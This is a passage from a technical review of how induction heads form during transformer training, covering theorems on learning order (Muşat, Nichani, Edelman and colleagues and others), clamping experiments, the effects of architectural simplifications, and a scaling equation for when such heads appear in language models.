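The input to their model is $n$ pairs, each an item and its label, followed by a repeat of one of the items. The model has to output that item's label. Items and labels are vectors of $D$ random numbers, drawn anew for every sequence, so the weights can't store which label goes with which item.

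The positions are random vectors too. Item $i$ has a position vector $p_i$, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. The model has to learn this swap to look one step back from a label to its item. The repeated item at the end has no position vector.

The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each layer appends its result to the residual stream instead of adding it, so nothing overlaps and the model needs no remapping. One matrix replaces each pair of key and query matrices, and there are no value matrices. This leaves $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 for $D = 32$. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the correct label.

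### Why training stays in 19 dimensions

The proof that only 19 coefficients can change relies on symmetry. Suppose we apply the same rotation or reflection $E$ to every item and label. The new vectors are exactly as likely as the old ones, so the average gradient stays the same. But the transformation also turns any block $G$ of the gradient that links items and labels to one another into $E^\top G E$. Therefore

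$$G = E^\top G E \quad \text{for every } E$$

Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this. If $E$ flips the sign of one coordinate, it also flips the sign of every off-diagonal entry in that row and column of $G$, so those entries must be zero. If $E$ swaps two coordinates, it swaps two diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal.

Blocks that link positions to positions have two free coefficients, one for the identity and one for the swap. Blocks that link items or labels to positions must be zero, because reversing the sign of all the positions would reverse the sign of the block. This leaves three coefficients in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output layer. Weights that start at zero have this form, and every step along the average gradient preserves it.

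Symmetry doesn't determine which of the 19 coefficients grow. In the simulations, only three became large:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, like the previous-token memory.
- $\beta$ makes the repeated item attend to the label that has copied the same item, like the matching memory.
- $\gamma$ copies the retrieved label to the output, like the output memory.

When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 coefficients at zero, the loss fell in almost the same way, and slightly sooner. They therefore analysed only the remaining three, a choice supported by the simulations but not by a proof.

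### The order theorem

All three coefficients start at zero and train together by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $T_\alpha$, $T_\beta$ and $T_\gamma$ be the times at which they first reach 1/2. Theorem 2 states that for long enough contexts

$$T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha, \qquad T_\gamma = \Theta(n), \quad T_\beta = \Theta(n^2), \quad T_\alpha = \Theta(n^2)$$

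where $\Theta(n)$ means "in proportion to $n$, up to constant factors". The output coefficient comes first, then the matching coefficient, then the previous-token coefficient.

The exact growth rates in the paper's appendix show why. In a long context, while attention is still nearly uniform, they simplify to

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{n}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2n^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\, \frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

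The matching coefficient can't grow until $\gamma$ is positive, and the previous-token coefficient can't grow until $\beta$ is positive. Bietti and colleagues' gradients have the same dependence, but here all three coefficients are trained together from the start, so the gradients alone determine the order.

Solving these equations gives approximate constants:

| Coefficient | Time to reach 1/2 | 100 pairs | 200 pairs |
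|---|---|---|---|
| Output, $\gamma$ | $0.69\,n$ | 69 | 139 |
| Matching, $\beta$ | $0.96\,n^2$ | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| Previous-token, $\alpha$ | $1.71\,n^2$ | 17,100 | 68,400 |

Doubling the number of pairs doubles the time for the output coefficient and quadruples the other two times. With 100 pairs, the output coefficient is ready in less than 1% of the time the matching coefficient takes. By itself, it lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.995, because it copies the average of the whole context.

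The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- All weights start at exactly zero.
- Only the three coefficients can learn.
- All items, labels and positions have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal, which requires $D$ to be at least $2n$.
- The repeated item always belongs to the last pair.
- No position can attend to itself.

Because of the last two, the right label is the only position that holds a trace of the item. The proof of the order requires the item to come from the last pair, but the circuit can form without this condition, as it did in simulations that chose the pair at random.

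Muşat and colleagues trained all the weights of a standard transformer, and it learned the same three links. They examined only the finished network, so their result is no evidence about the order in which it learned them.

### What a coefficient of 1/2 means

The theorem doesn't imply that a working matching head appears before a working previous-token head, because a coefficient of 1/2 has almost no effect on attention. With 100 pairs and both key-query coefficients at 1/2, attention from the repeated item to the right label is 0.502%, compared with 0.5% under uniform attention.

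The order also depends on the threshold. The exact growth rates imply that, throughout training,

$$\alpha + \frac{e^{\alpha}-1}{2n-2} = \frac{\beta^2}{2}$$

In a long context, $\alpha$ is therefore close to half the square of $\beta$ at first. It stays below $\beta$ until both are about 2, then overtakes it. With 100 pairs, $\beta$ is only 2.5 when $\alpha$ reaches 3, so with a threshold of 3 the previous-token coefficient would have come first. Muşat and colleagues lowered the threshold for these two coefficients to 0.1 in the simulations that checked their theorem, to make the gap easier to see. The previous-token coefficient takes 4.3 times as long as the matching coefficient to reach 0.1, and 1.8 times as long to reach 1/2.

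Attention becomes sharp only at a time of about $2.5\,n^2$, when the two coefficients speed up each other's growth. By a rough calculation for 100 pairs, the first layer puts half its attention on the right item slightly before the second layer puts half on the right label. The gap is well under 1% of the training time so far, so someone watching only the attention weights would see the two heads appear almost together. The theorem therefore describes which link starts to grow first.

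Gonon and colleagues saw this in 2026 in standard transformers with all weights trained. The previous-token and induction scores rose together as the loss fell. They varied the architecture (GPT-2 and Llama 3), the number of layers from 2 to 32, and the context length up to 1,024. The timing and sharpness of the drop in loss changed, but whenever a model solved the task, both scores rose with the drop. Because these scores measure attention, they would not reveal a long period in which the weights grow while attention stays almost uniform. The result is compatible with Muşat and colleagues' order but doesn't confirm it.

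### How the first layer can come first

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that the two attention layers can also be learned in the opposite order. Each of their training sequences comes from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The model has to estimate the chain's transition probabilities from the sequence, which it can do with an induction head that averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

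They train the first layer to completion and then the second. By the end of training, the first layer puts all of its attention on the previous token except for a fraction of order $1/T$, where $T$ is the sequence length. The loss approaches the lowest possible value as the sequences get longer. Their theorem also covers sequences in which a token depends on some other fixed position, in which case the first layer learns to attend to that position instead.

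This is compatible with Bietti and colleagues' Lemma 5, in which the previous-token memory has no gradient until the other two memories contain something, because Nichani and colleagues supply both from the start. They fix the output matrix at the correct solution and start the second-layer matrix at a small number $b_0$ times the identity, so it already stores every matching pair weakly. The first layer's gradient is proportional to $b_0$, so the first stage would learn nothing if $b_0$ were zero.

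Nichani and colleagues also explain why the first layer picks the previous token. The gradient that links position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is governed by

$$g_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_j)}{\mu(s_i)}\right] - 1$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the states at the two positions, $\pi(s_i \mid s_j)$ is the chain's probability of moving from $s_j$ to $s_i$ in one step, and $\mu(s_i)$ is how often $s_i$ occurs overall. The average is over chains and sequences. For the previous token, this average equals the $\chi^2$-mutual information, which measures how much information one token carries about another. Tokens further back influence the current token only through the previous one, so they can't carry more information about it. The link to the previous token therefore grows fastest.

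For example, take a chain with two states, A and B, and let $\lambda$ be the probability that A follows A minus the probability that A follows B. For a token $k$ steps back, the formula reduces to the average of $\lambda^{k+1}$. If both probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this average is 1/6 for one step back, 0 for two, 1/15 for three and 0 for four. The previous token gets the largest boost, but the token three steps back also gets one when it should not.

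In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found while training transformers that the first layer's position weights favoured looking back an odd number of steps shortly before the loss dropped, although only one step is useful. They derived the same bias from the gradients of a smaller model.

### Three stages that start almost finished

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends the staged approach to chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones. The model's first attention layer has several heads that copy earlier tokens. A feed-forward network selects which copies to compare, and a second attention layer matches the selected copies and copies the answer. Chen, Sheen and colleagues train the feed-forward network first, then the first attention layer, then the strength of the second.

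Chen, Sheen and colleagues expect the same stages to arise in joint training because the three parts converge at very different speeds. The feed-forward network's selection improves exponentially fast, the first layer's attention sharpens polynomially, and the second layer's strength eventually grows only logarithmically.

This is hard to apply to training from scratch because most of the copying circuit exists before the first training step. In the experiments, each first-layer head started with a weight of 3 on one particular distance and 0.01 on the other two, which gives that distance about 91% of the head's attention. The second layer is built to compare like with like and has only one number to learn.

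They also trained all the parts together, after adding key, query and value matrices to the first layer. In their data, each token depended on the previous two. The feed-forward network first selected the wrong pair, the tokens two and three steps back. It later shifted to the right pair, and the loss then fell sharply. At the end, the right pair had only about 60% of the selection weight, compared with close to 100% in staged training. Joint training reached a similar circuit, but the theorem doesn't predict the early selection of the wrong pair.

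Other theorems also start from a finished first layer. Wang and colleagues' four-phase theorem describes only what happens after that layer is trained. Gonon and colleagues' theorem fixes a perfect previous-token head and the correct value matrix, and trains only the matching. If the loss goes to zero and certain other conditions hold, the matching matrix keeps growing, and its direction approaches the one that separates right from wrong positions by the widest margin. The theorem describes how matching becomes sharp, but it doesn't show which part would have been learned first.

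### Copying before knowing where to look

The claim that the output side learns first has some support from ordinary transformers. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models on chains of two or three states, with a new chain for every sequence and all the weights free. They then compared the model's predictions with three strategies:

1. Give every state the same probability.
2. Predict each state according to how often it has occurred in the sequence so far (in-context unigrams).
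3. Predict each state according to how often it has followed the current one in the sequence (in-context bigrams).

The models went through these strategies in order. They quickly reached the second, stayed close to it for a long time, and then switched rapidly to the third as an induction head formed. A model with only one layer never switched to the third. Models with three heads per layer, trained on chains in which each token depends on the previous two, went through an additional stage.

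A working output memory produces the second strategy when attention is uniform, so the output-first account predicts this phase. The evidence is indirect, though, because a first-layer head can also copy an average of the context straight to the output.

To separate matching from looking one step back, Edelman and colleagues analysed a smaller model with two trained parts, a matrix that compares states and a list with one weight for each distance. Both start out uniform and change at every training step. For chains with two states, the first training step strengthens links between identical states about four times as much as links between different ones, so matching begins immediately.

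The distance weights learn nothing useful in that step. The gain falls smoothly with distance, and in a sequence of 100 tokens the current token gains about 2% more than the previous one. The previous token gets the largest weight only after the second step. In this model, matching comes before the previous-token link, as in Muşat and colleagues' theorem, without anyone imposing that order. For the full transformer, Edelman and colleagues describe the evidence as less clear.

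One of Edelman and colleagues' experiments is hard to reconcile with the output-first account. They changed the training chains so that the overall frequency of each state no longer helped to predict the next one. The models then learned the bigram strategy much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Edelman and colleagues conclude that the unigram strategy probably delays the induction head. But in Bietti and colleagues' derivation, the output memory learns because the right answer is overrepresented in the context, so removing that surplus should make learning harder. The difference may come from vocabulary size, though nobody seems to have tested this. An output memory for two or three states has very few pairs to learn, so random starting weights might provide enough of them, which is much less likely with 65 characters.

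### What each part is waiting for

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar intermediate state on a different task. Its transformer receives two images with their labels, then a third image from one of the same two classes, and has to predict the third image's label. The labels are drawn from a set of five and assigned at random for each sequence. The model learned to copy labels from the context before it learned to match the images. At that stage it gave roughly equal probability to the two labels in the context, so it was right 50% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among all five.

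The researchers then measured how the parts hold one another up, using a technique they call clamping. They replaced the activations of some parts with correct ones throughout training and let the rest of the network learn. Unlike freezing a matrix at its random starting values, clamping shows what happens when a part works perfectly from the beginning. They used a network with a single active head in the second layer:

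| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer's attention to the previous token | Copying in the first layer, matching, copying to the output | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching, copying to the output | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | First layer, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
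| First layer, copying to the output | Matching | Almost no plateau |
| First layer, matching | Copying to the output | Smooth exponential fall |

A plateau appeared whenever at least two of the three main parts still had to learn, and it nearly vanished when only one did, as expected if each part's gradient depends on the others. It also means that the parts all learn slowly until each is good enough to help the rest, rather than one finishing before the next begins.

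Supplying the previous-token head's attention pattern made little difference by itself. The first layer's output matrices were also untrained in this network, so attending to the previous token didn't yet give the second layer a usable copy of that token. In Bietti and colleagues' simplified model, frozen random matrices make that copy from the start. The result could therefore still be consistent with the previous-token head being the last obstacle, as Muşat and colleagues' theorem might suggest.

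Which part takes longest to learn depends on the data. When the researchers increased the number of image classes, matching became harder to learn but copying to the output didn't. When they increased the number of labels, copying became much harder and matching was unaffected. Both changes delayed the overall drop in loss. So copying can be the first part the model starts to learn and still take the longest if there are many labels.

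Larger networks complicate the idea of a single order. When the second layer had eight heads, several became induction heads. The researchers retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one of these heads active. Every head learned the task, but at a different time, so its random starting weights affected how fast it learned. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network and the strongest there. The second to emerge was one of the slower heads when active alone, so it may have benefited from the head that was already working.

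The first layer had three previous-token heads, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. In such a network, one induction head may already work while another is only starting to form.

### Imposed and observed orders compared

In the table, "imposed" means the researchers chose the order or supplied a part in advance, and "found" means the order emerged while the listed parts trained together.

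| Model | Task | Training scheme | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues, derivation | Copying the token after a trigger | One step per matrix | Imposed: output, matching, previous-token |
| Bietti and colleagues, joint run | The same, with Shakespeare character pairs | All four matrices together | Found: global pairs and output memory start early, full copying comes later |
| Nichani and colleagues | New Markov chain in each sequence | First layer, then second, with the output fixed | Imposed: previous-token, matching |
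| Chen, Sheen and colleagues, theorem | Chains with several relevant earlier tokens | Feed-forward network, first attention layer, second attention layer | Imposed: selection, previous tokens, strength of matching |
| Chen, Sheen and colleagues, joint run | The same | All parts together | Found: wrong selection first, then the right one |
| Wang and colleagues | Copying by distance and by content | First layer, then second | Imposed: previous-token first. Found in the second layer: distance before content |
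| Muşat and colleagues | Recalling an item's label | Three coefficients together | Found: output, matching, previous-token, at a threshold of 1/2 |
| Edelman and colleagues, small model | Two-state Markov chains | Both parts together, with the output fixed | Found: matching, previous-token |
| Edelman and colleagues, transformer | Markov chains with two or three states | All weights together | Found: context frequencies, then induction head; order of the layers unclear |
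| *What needs to go right for an induction head?* | Recalling an image's label | All weights together | Found: copying either label, then the right one; the parts depend on one another |
| Gonon and colleagues, transformers | Matching correlated random vectors | All weights together | Found: attention in both heads sharpens together |
| Gonon and colleagues, theorem | Exact matching of random vectors | Matching only | Imposed: previous-token head and value matrix supplied |

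## What changes when the simplifications are removed

Most of the proofs so far describe networks with large parts frozen, merged or left out. In 2023, Bietti and colleagues checked whether this matters by training a fuller version of their model on the same task. They trained every parameter, including the embeddings. They also replaced the linear feed-forward matrix with a two-layer network containing a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and normalised the input to each block. They reported in *Birth of a Transformer* that the loss, the in-context accuracy and the recall scores developed much as they had in the simplified model.

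This is good evidence that the same memories form in a less artificial network. But the researchers made all the changes in one run, so the effect of each change is unknown, and they used the same synthetic data. They also didn't repeat the freezing experiment on the fuller model, so nobody knows whether its output memory has to be learned first or only tends to be.

| Simplification | What it makes easier | What is known without it |
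|---|---|---|
| Single key-query matrix | All attention scores come from one list of pairs | One gradient step on two matrices stores the same pairs; later steps may favour a few directions |
| Frozen random embeddings | Stored pairs keep the same, nearly orthogonal vectors | Similar recall scores in the 2023 run; a different kind of storage on other tasks |
| Frozen value matrices | The first layer's copies are known in advance | Trained networks reach the same links; the theory is only a sketch |
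| No layer normalisation | Logits are plain sums of stored strengths | Little effect on the first steps, more later |
| Linear feed-forward layer | The loss is convex and the best matrix is known | A nonlinear layer can store more, but how it learns to is open |
| One head per layer | Each matrix has one job | Several heads share a job |

### Two matrices in place of one

In an ordinary attention head, training changes both the query and key matrices, and the head's dimension limits the rank of their product. In a 128-dimensional model with four heads, each head usually has only 32 dimensions.

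The appendix of *Birth of a Transformer* argues that a product can store the same pairs as a single matrix. Suppose a gradient step on a single matrix would add $W_* = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. Replace that matrix with $UV$, where $U$ is $d \times d'$, $V$ is $d' \times d$, and $d'$ is the head dimension. Both start at random values $U_0$ and $V_0$, with entries of variance $1/d$. By the chain rule, the step on $U$ adds $W_* V_0^\top$ and the step on $V$ adds $U_0^\top W_*$, so

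$$U = U_0 + \sum_i y_i\,(V_0 x_i)^\top, \qquad V = V_0 + \sum_i (U_0^\top y_i)\, x_i^\top$$

Each factor is now an associative memory. $V_0$ compresses every $x_i$ into a code of $d'$ numbers, and the new part of $U$ pairs that code with $y_i$. The new part of $V$ pairs $x_i$ with a compressed code of $y_i$, which $U_0$ roughly decodes.

An input $x_i$ can therefore reach $y_i by two routes, through the old $V$ and the new $U$ or through the new $V$ and the old $U$. Each route contributes $d'/d$, so multiplying the product by $d/(2d')$ gives the pair a strength of about 1. The other two terms, old $V$ with old $U$ and new $V$ with new $U$, are roughly zero because they compare codes made by unrelated random matrices.

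The head dimension matters because the compressed codes also have to be nearly orthogonal. With a head dimension of 8, their typical overlap is 0.35, compared with 0.09 for 128. For 65 pairs and $d = 128$, a rough calculation gives these scores, with the right partner scoring about 1 on average:

| Storage | Typical size of a wrong score | Highest of 64 wrong scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 0.14 | 0.3 |
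| Product, head dimension 128 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Product, head dimension 32 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| Product, head dimension 8 | 0.46 | 1.1 |

With 32 dimensions, most pairs would survive. With 8, a wrong partner would often win.

The argument covers one step and needs random starting values, since the two factors would get no gradient if both were zero. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) studies later training, when separate key and query matrices start small. They stay small until they pass a critical size, then grow while the value and feed-forward matrices barely change. After rescaling, each tends towards rank one (a single outer product) if the matrix that governs their growth has a unique largest singular value, so that one direction is stronger than all the others.

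A rank-one key-query matrix could correctly match at most two of the 65 tokens. Its score for query $u$ and key $v$ is $(v^\top a)(b^\top u)$ for some fixed vectors $a$ and $b$, so the same key scores highest for every query with a positive $b^\top u$, and another key scores highest for every query with a negative one.

If all characters were equally common, the condition would probably fail, because every token's link would receive the same gradient. With the character frequencies in Shakespeare, one direction could dominate for a while, and the most common triggers might be learned first. Small networks evidently get past this stage. Muşat and colleagues trained separate query and key matrices on 32 tokens and 32 positions, and the trained second layer had links for the whole range of tokens.

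### Embeddings that move

Freezing the embeddings lets the strengths of stored pairs accumulate over many steps. If an embedding moves until its overlap with its old version is 0.9, a pair stored earlier with that embedding keeps 90% of its strength. If both of its vectors move that far, the pair keeps 81%. Slow movement is therefore harmless, as long as later steps refresh the pairs.

Training can also give related tokens similar embeddings, which is a bigger problem for matching. Suppose the embeddings of "a" and "e" overlap by 0.5, and so do their first-layer copies. In the plain sum of outer products, a query for "a" then scores 1.25 on a copy of "a" and 1.0 on a copy of "e". At a strength of 10, the right position gets only 12 times the weight of the wrong one, compared with about 22,000 times for orthogonal vectors. A trained matrix could correct for the overlap by weighting the pairs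 differently. The high recall scores in the 2023 run suggest that overlaps did little harm there.

In other tasks, training the embeddings can change the kind of memory a model uses. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorize which nodes of a graph are neighbours. An associative memory stores the neighbours in a matrix and leaves the embeddings arbitrary. In the trained models, the dot products of the embeddings instead reflected distance in the graph, even between nodes that never appeared together in training. The paper calls this geometric memory.

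Small versions of the same models could store the graphs associatively when the embeddings were frozen and everything else was unchanged, so the difference didn't come from a lack of capacity. When the embeddings were trained, the associative memory formed first. On one tiny graph it took two gradient steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. If the copying task behaves the same way, the frozen model may describe the start of training better than the end.

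The global bigram memory is the part of Bietti and colleagues' model most likely to be affected, because it stores which tokens follow which. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), including Bietti, give an example of how such knowledge can be stored in the embeddings instead of the feed-forward layer. Their one-layer transformer memorizes facts about $N$ subjects, each with $R$ attributes such as a birthplace and an occupation. They proved that an embedding dimension proportional to $R \log N$ is enough if each subject's embedding contains codes for all its attributes. The feed-forward layer then only has to select the requested attribute.

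They tested this by freezing a trained feed-forward layer and giving the subjects new embeddings suited to an entirely new set of facts. The frozen layer answered correctly without retraining, which a table of stored facts could not do. The two designs have a similar total number of parameters, since the facts move into the embeddings. In such a network, a measure that checks $W_F$ for the pairs would miss them.

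Neither study involves copying from context. The copying memories may benefit less from a geometric arrangement, because they link each token to another version of itself and the same rule applies to every token. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) found that associative storage fits what it calls symmetric relational worlds, and that in other settings geometric storage can coexist with it or replace it. According to the paper, geometric structure found in a trained model may also be incidental.

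Theorists have made more progress on random embeddings than on trained ones. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses gradient descent on a factual recall task with limited data and overlapping embeddings. The analysis removes two idealizations from Bietti and colleagues' derivation, but it applies to a one-layer model that recalls facts.

### Value matrices that move

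The frozen value matrices similarly fix the first layer's copy $w_1(k)$ of every token, so the pairs that the matching memory has to store stay the same throughout training and researchers can list them in advance. If the first layer's value and output matrices are also trained, the copies change while the matching memory is storing links to them.

Muşat and colleagues' standard transformer formed the circuit even though its value matrices were also being trained, but their proofs leave those matrices out. *Assign and Add* also simplifies, by assuming that the value and output matrices map embeddings to new, orthogonal directions.

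The most general recent theorem also keeps this assumption. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the symmetry argument behind the 19 coefficients to any number of layers and heads and to many copying tasks. The theorem still requires fixed orthonormal embeddings, merged key-query matrices and fixed value maps. Trained value maps could rotate token and position information or mix the two, and the paper only sketches how to handle this.

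### Why normalisation stops a pair from being stored twice

Layer normalisation rescales the vectors inside a network to a standard length. Bietti and colleagues study a simple version that divides the output of a memory by its length, so the logits come from $Wx/\lVert Wx \rVert$. For one input $x$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ is then

$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_k \frac{p(k \mid x) - \hat p(k \mid x)}{\lVert Wx \rVert}\left(I - \frac{(Wx)(Wx)^\top}{\lVert Wx \rVert^2}\right) w_U(k)\, x^\top$$

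The prediction error and the outer product are the same as before. The new factor in brackets removes the part of $w_U(k)$ that points along $Wx$. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $w_U(k)$ and $Wx$, the step along $w_U(k)$ is multiplied by $1 - c^2$. At the start, $c$ is typically about 0.09 in 128 dimensions, so the step loses less than 1%. At $c = 0.9$ only 19% of the step remains, and at $c = 0.99$ only 2%.

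Once $x$ retrieves the right unembedding, further steps therefore barely strengthen the pair, even if the predicted probability is still too low. Bietti and colleagues hope this keeps the weights from growing too large and makes the strengths of common and rare tokens more equal, since common pairs stop growing first. Because the factor is close to 1 at initialization, they conclude that normalisation doesn't affect their analysis of single steps.

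Normalisation also limits the probability the model can give the right character. If the output and the unembeddings all have length 1, no logit can exceed 1, and that probability can't rise above about 4%. A common version of normalisation makes vectors $\sqrt{d}$ times as long, which allows a logit of 11.3 and a probability of about 99.9%.

The fuller 2023 run isn't a direct test of this formula, because it normalised the inputs to each block, which affects attention differently. After the first layer, a position in the hand-built circuit holds four vectors of length 1 (its token, its position and the copies of both from the previous position), so their sum has a length of about 2. Scaling that sum to length 1 halves each part. A match between a query and a key then scores a quarter as much, so the matching memory has to be four times as strong to compensate.

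### Storing sets of tokens

A linear memory treats each item in its input separately, which lets it ignore irrelevant items but prevents it from learning an answer that depends on a combination. Suppose the sets {a, b} and {c, d} should return P, while {a, c} and {b, d} should return Q. Let $s_x$ be the amount by which item $x$ raises P's score above Q's. The first two sets require $s_a + s_b$ and $s_c + s_d$ to be positive, so the sum of all four values must be positive. The last two sets require the same sum to be negative, so no matrix can give the right answer for all four sets.

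A feed-forward layer with a nonlinear function can store these sets. Bietti and colleagues give the construction

$$F(x) = \sum_{(I,J)} v_J\; \sigma\big(u_I^\top x - b\big), \qquad u_I = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|I|}} \sum_{i \in I} u_i$$

where $I$ is a set of inputs, $J$ is its answer, and $\sigma$ returns zero for negative numbers. Each stored set has its own neuron. If the input is {a, b} scaled to length 1, the neuron for {a, b} gets a score of about 1. The neurons for {a, c} and {b, d} get 0.5, and the neuron for {c, d} gets 0. With a threshold $b$ of 0.75, only the right neuron responds.

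Larger sets are harder to separate. If sets can have up to $m$ members, the closest wrong match is a set with one member missing, which scores $\sqrt{(m-1)/m}$. For $m = 4$ this is 0.87, which leaves less room for errors from imperfect orthogonality. The threshold can also increase the memory's capacity for single tokens, because it removes small overlaps before they add up.

In the copying task, recognising triggers from the current and copied characters in this way would take 4,225 neurons, one for every ordered pair of 65 characters. The standard transformer in Bietti and colleagues' first experiment had 512 neurons per layer, so it would have to share neurons between pairs or handle only the most useful pairs.

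The construction shows what a nonlinear layer can store, but Bietti and colleagues leave open how training would find it. Later work has mostly not addressed this question. Even *What One Cannot, Two Can*, whose construction relies on nonlinear layers, analyses gradient descent only in a reduced model that matches a single token.

Musat and colleagues' 2026 paper argues that its symmetry theorem still holds when normalisation and feed-forward layers are added. For normalisation this is plausible, because the symmetries leave a vector's mean and length unchanged. The argument for feed-forward layers has a gap, because it requires the nonlinear function to give the same result whether it is applied before or after the symmetry. This is true for tokens, where the symmetry only swaps coordinates, but it can fail for positions, where the symmetry is a rotation. For example, rotating (1, 0) by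 180 degrees and then applying a ReLU gives (0, 0), while applying the ReLU first and then rotating gives (−1, 0).

### When several heads share a job

Bietti and colleagues also tested a two-layer model with four heads per layer. One head in the first layer attended to the previous token much more than the others did, while several heads in the second layer shared the induction behaviour. The circuit still formed, but they could not identify any single matrix in the second layer as the matching memory. They add that different heads or layers can take on these roles in another training run, so finding them usually requires interventions.

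They reported this check as attention maps of the trained model, which show where each head attends but not whether the heads stored the same pairs, divided the tokens between them, or learned at different times.

Sharing also makes it harder to judge how much one head matters. In experiments on which training examples promote induction heads, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the heads of a language model with 14 million parameters mostly changed in the same direction. In a model with 160 million parameters, some induction heads became much weaker while others became stronger, apparently compensating for the loss.

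How heads share parameters may influence where induction heads form. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model in which keys and values come from the same compressed vector. Five of the model's 192 heads were induction heads, all in layer 12. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to be in one layer, but this is a hypothesis based on a single model.

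A network with more than two layers can form the circuit in several places, even with only one head per layer. Musat and colleagues trained three-layer models, where the circuit's two heads can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Which circuit formed depended on the starting values of two matching links, often with a sharp boundary between outcomes. A strong start for a circuit's own link wasn't always enough, since the circuit in layers 1 and 2 also seemed to need a strong start for the link between layers 2 and 3, which it doesn't use. The researchers propose that this link strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which in turn hinders the one in layers 1 and 3.

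Their theorem also describes competition between the induction head and stored token pairs. In a two-layer model, the weights can change in 28 directions, and they grow along four: the three links of the induction head and one that stores fixed pairs in the output layer. The model learns the fixed pairs first, and the induction head then gets almost no gradient from examples those pairs already predict. If the pairs predict 80% of the examples, the induction head keeps about 20% of its gradient. The theorem guarantees that weights starting within these 28 directions stay within them. The evidence that training moves randomly initialized networks towards these directions is only experimental.

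## Induction heads in language models trained on text

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because feed-forward layers make the weights of larger models much harder to analyse. The evidence from models trained on text is therefore mostly about when copying heads form and which data produce them. It doesn't show whether the heads' matrices store the pairs that a recall score would be used to measure.

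### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In language models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. (Aoyama and colleagues give this range as 1 to 3 billion.) The loss curve has a bump at this point, and the models gained most of their in-context learning ability at the same time. Olsson and colleagues measured that ability by subtracting the average loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th.

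The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement, since something else that changed in the same period could have caused both. But when the researchers altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the jump in in-context learning shifted too. When they disabled the induction heads in small trained models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. The evidence for large models is still correlational.

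Whether induction heads account for most in-context learning also depends on what "in-context learning" means. Many people use it to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt, which found that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, does this. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports that function vector heads emerge later than induction heads.

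Part of the learning order seen in the synthetic task seems to carry over to text. Aoyama and colleagues cite both Olsson's and Bietti's work for the finding that models learn bigrams before they form induction heads.

### An equation for when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the settings of a training run determine when induction heads appear. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, and added six existing Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight lines to the curve, and took the first bend as the point of formation. Across 35 models, the number of updates before this point was approximately

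$$U = \frac{A}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}, \qquad A = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

where $B$ is the batch size (the number of sequences per update) and $C$ is the context size in tokens. Each update processes $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens before formation is about $A\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$. Doubling the context size reduces the number of updates by 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates by 23% and increases the tokens by 55%.

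The researchers repeated six of the configurations with different random seeds. The observed values below are averages over three runs:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the equation | Updates observed | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,000 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
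| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The equation's predictions are usually off by no more than a third, but they are much less accurate for the longest context. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens. This overstates the fit, because both token counts include the batch and context sizes by construction. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

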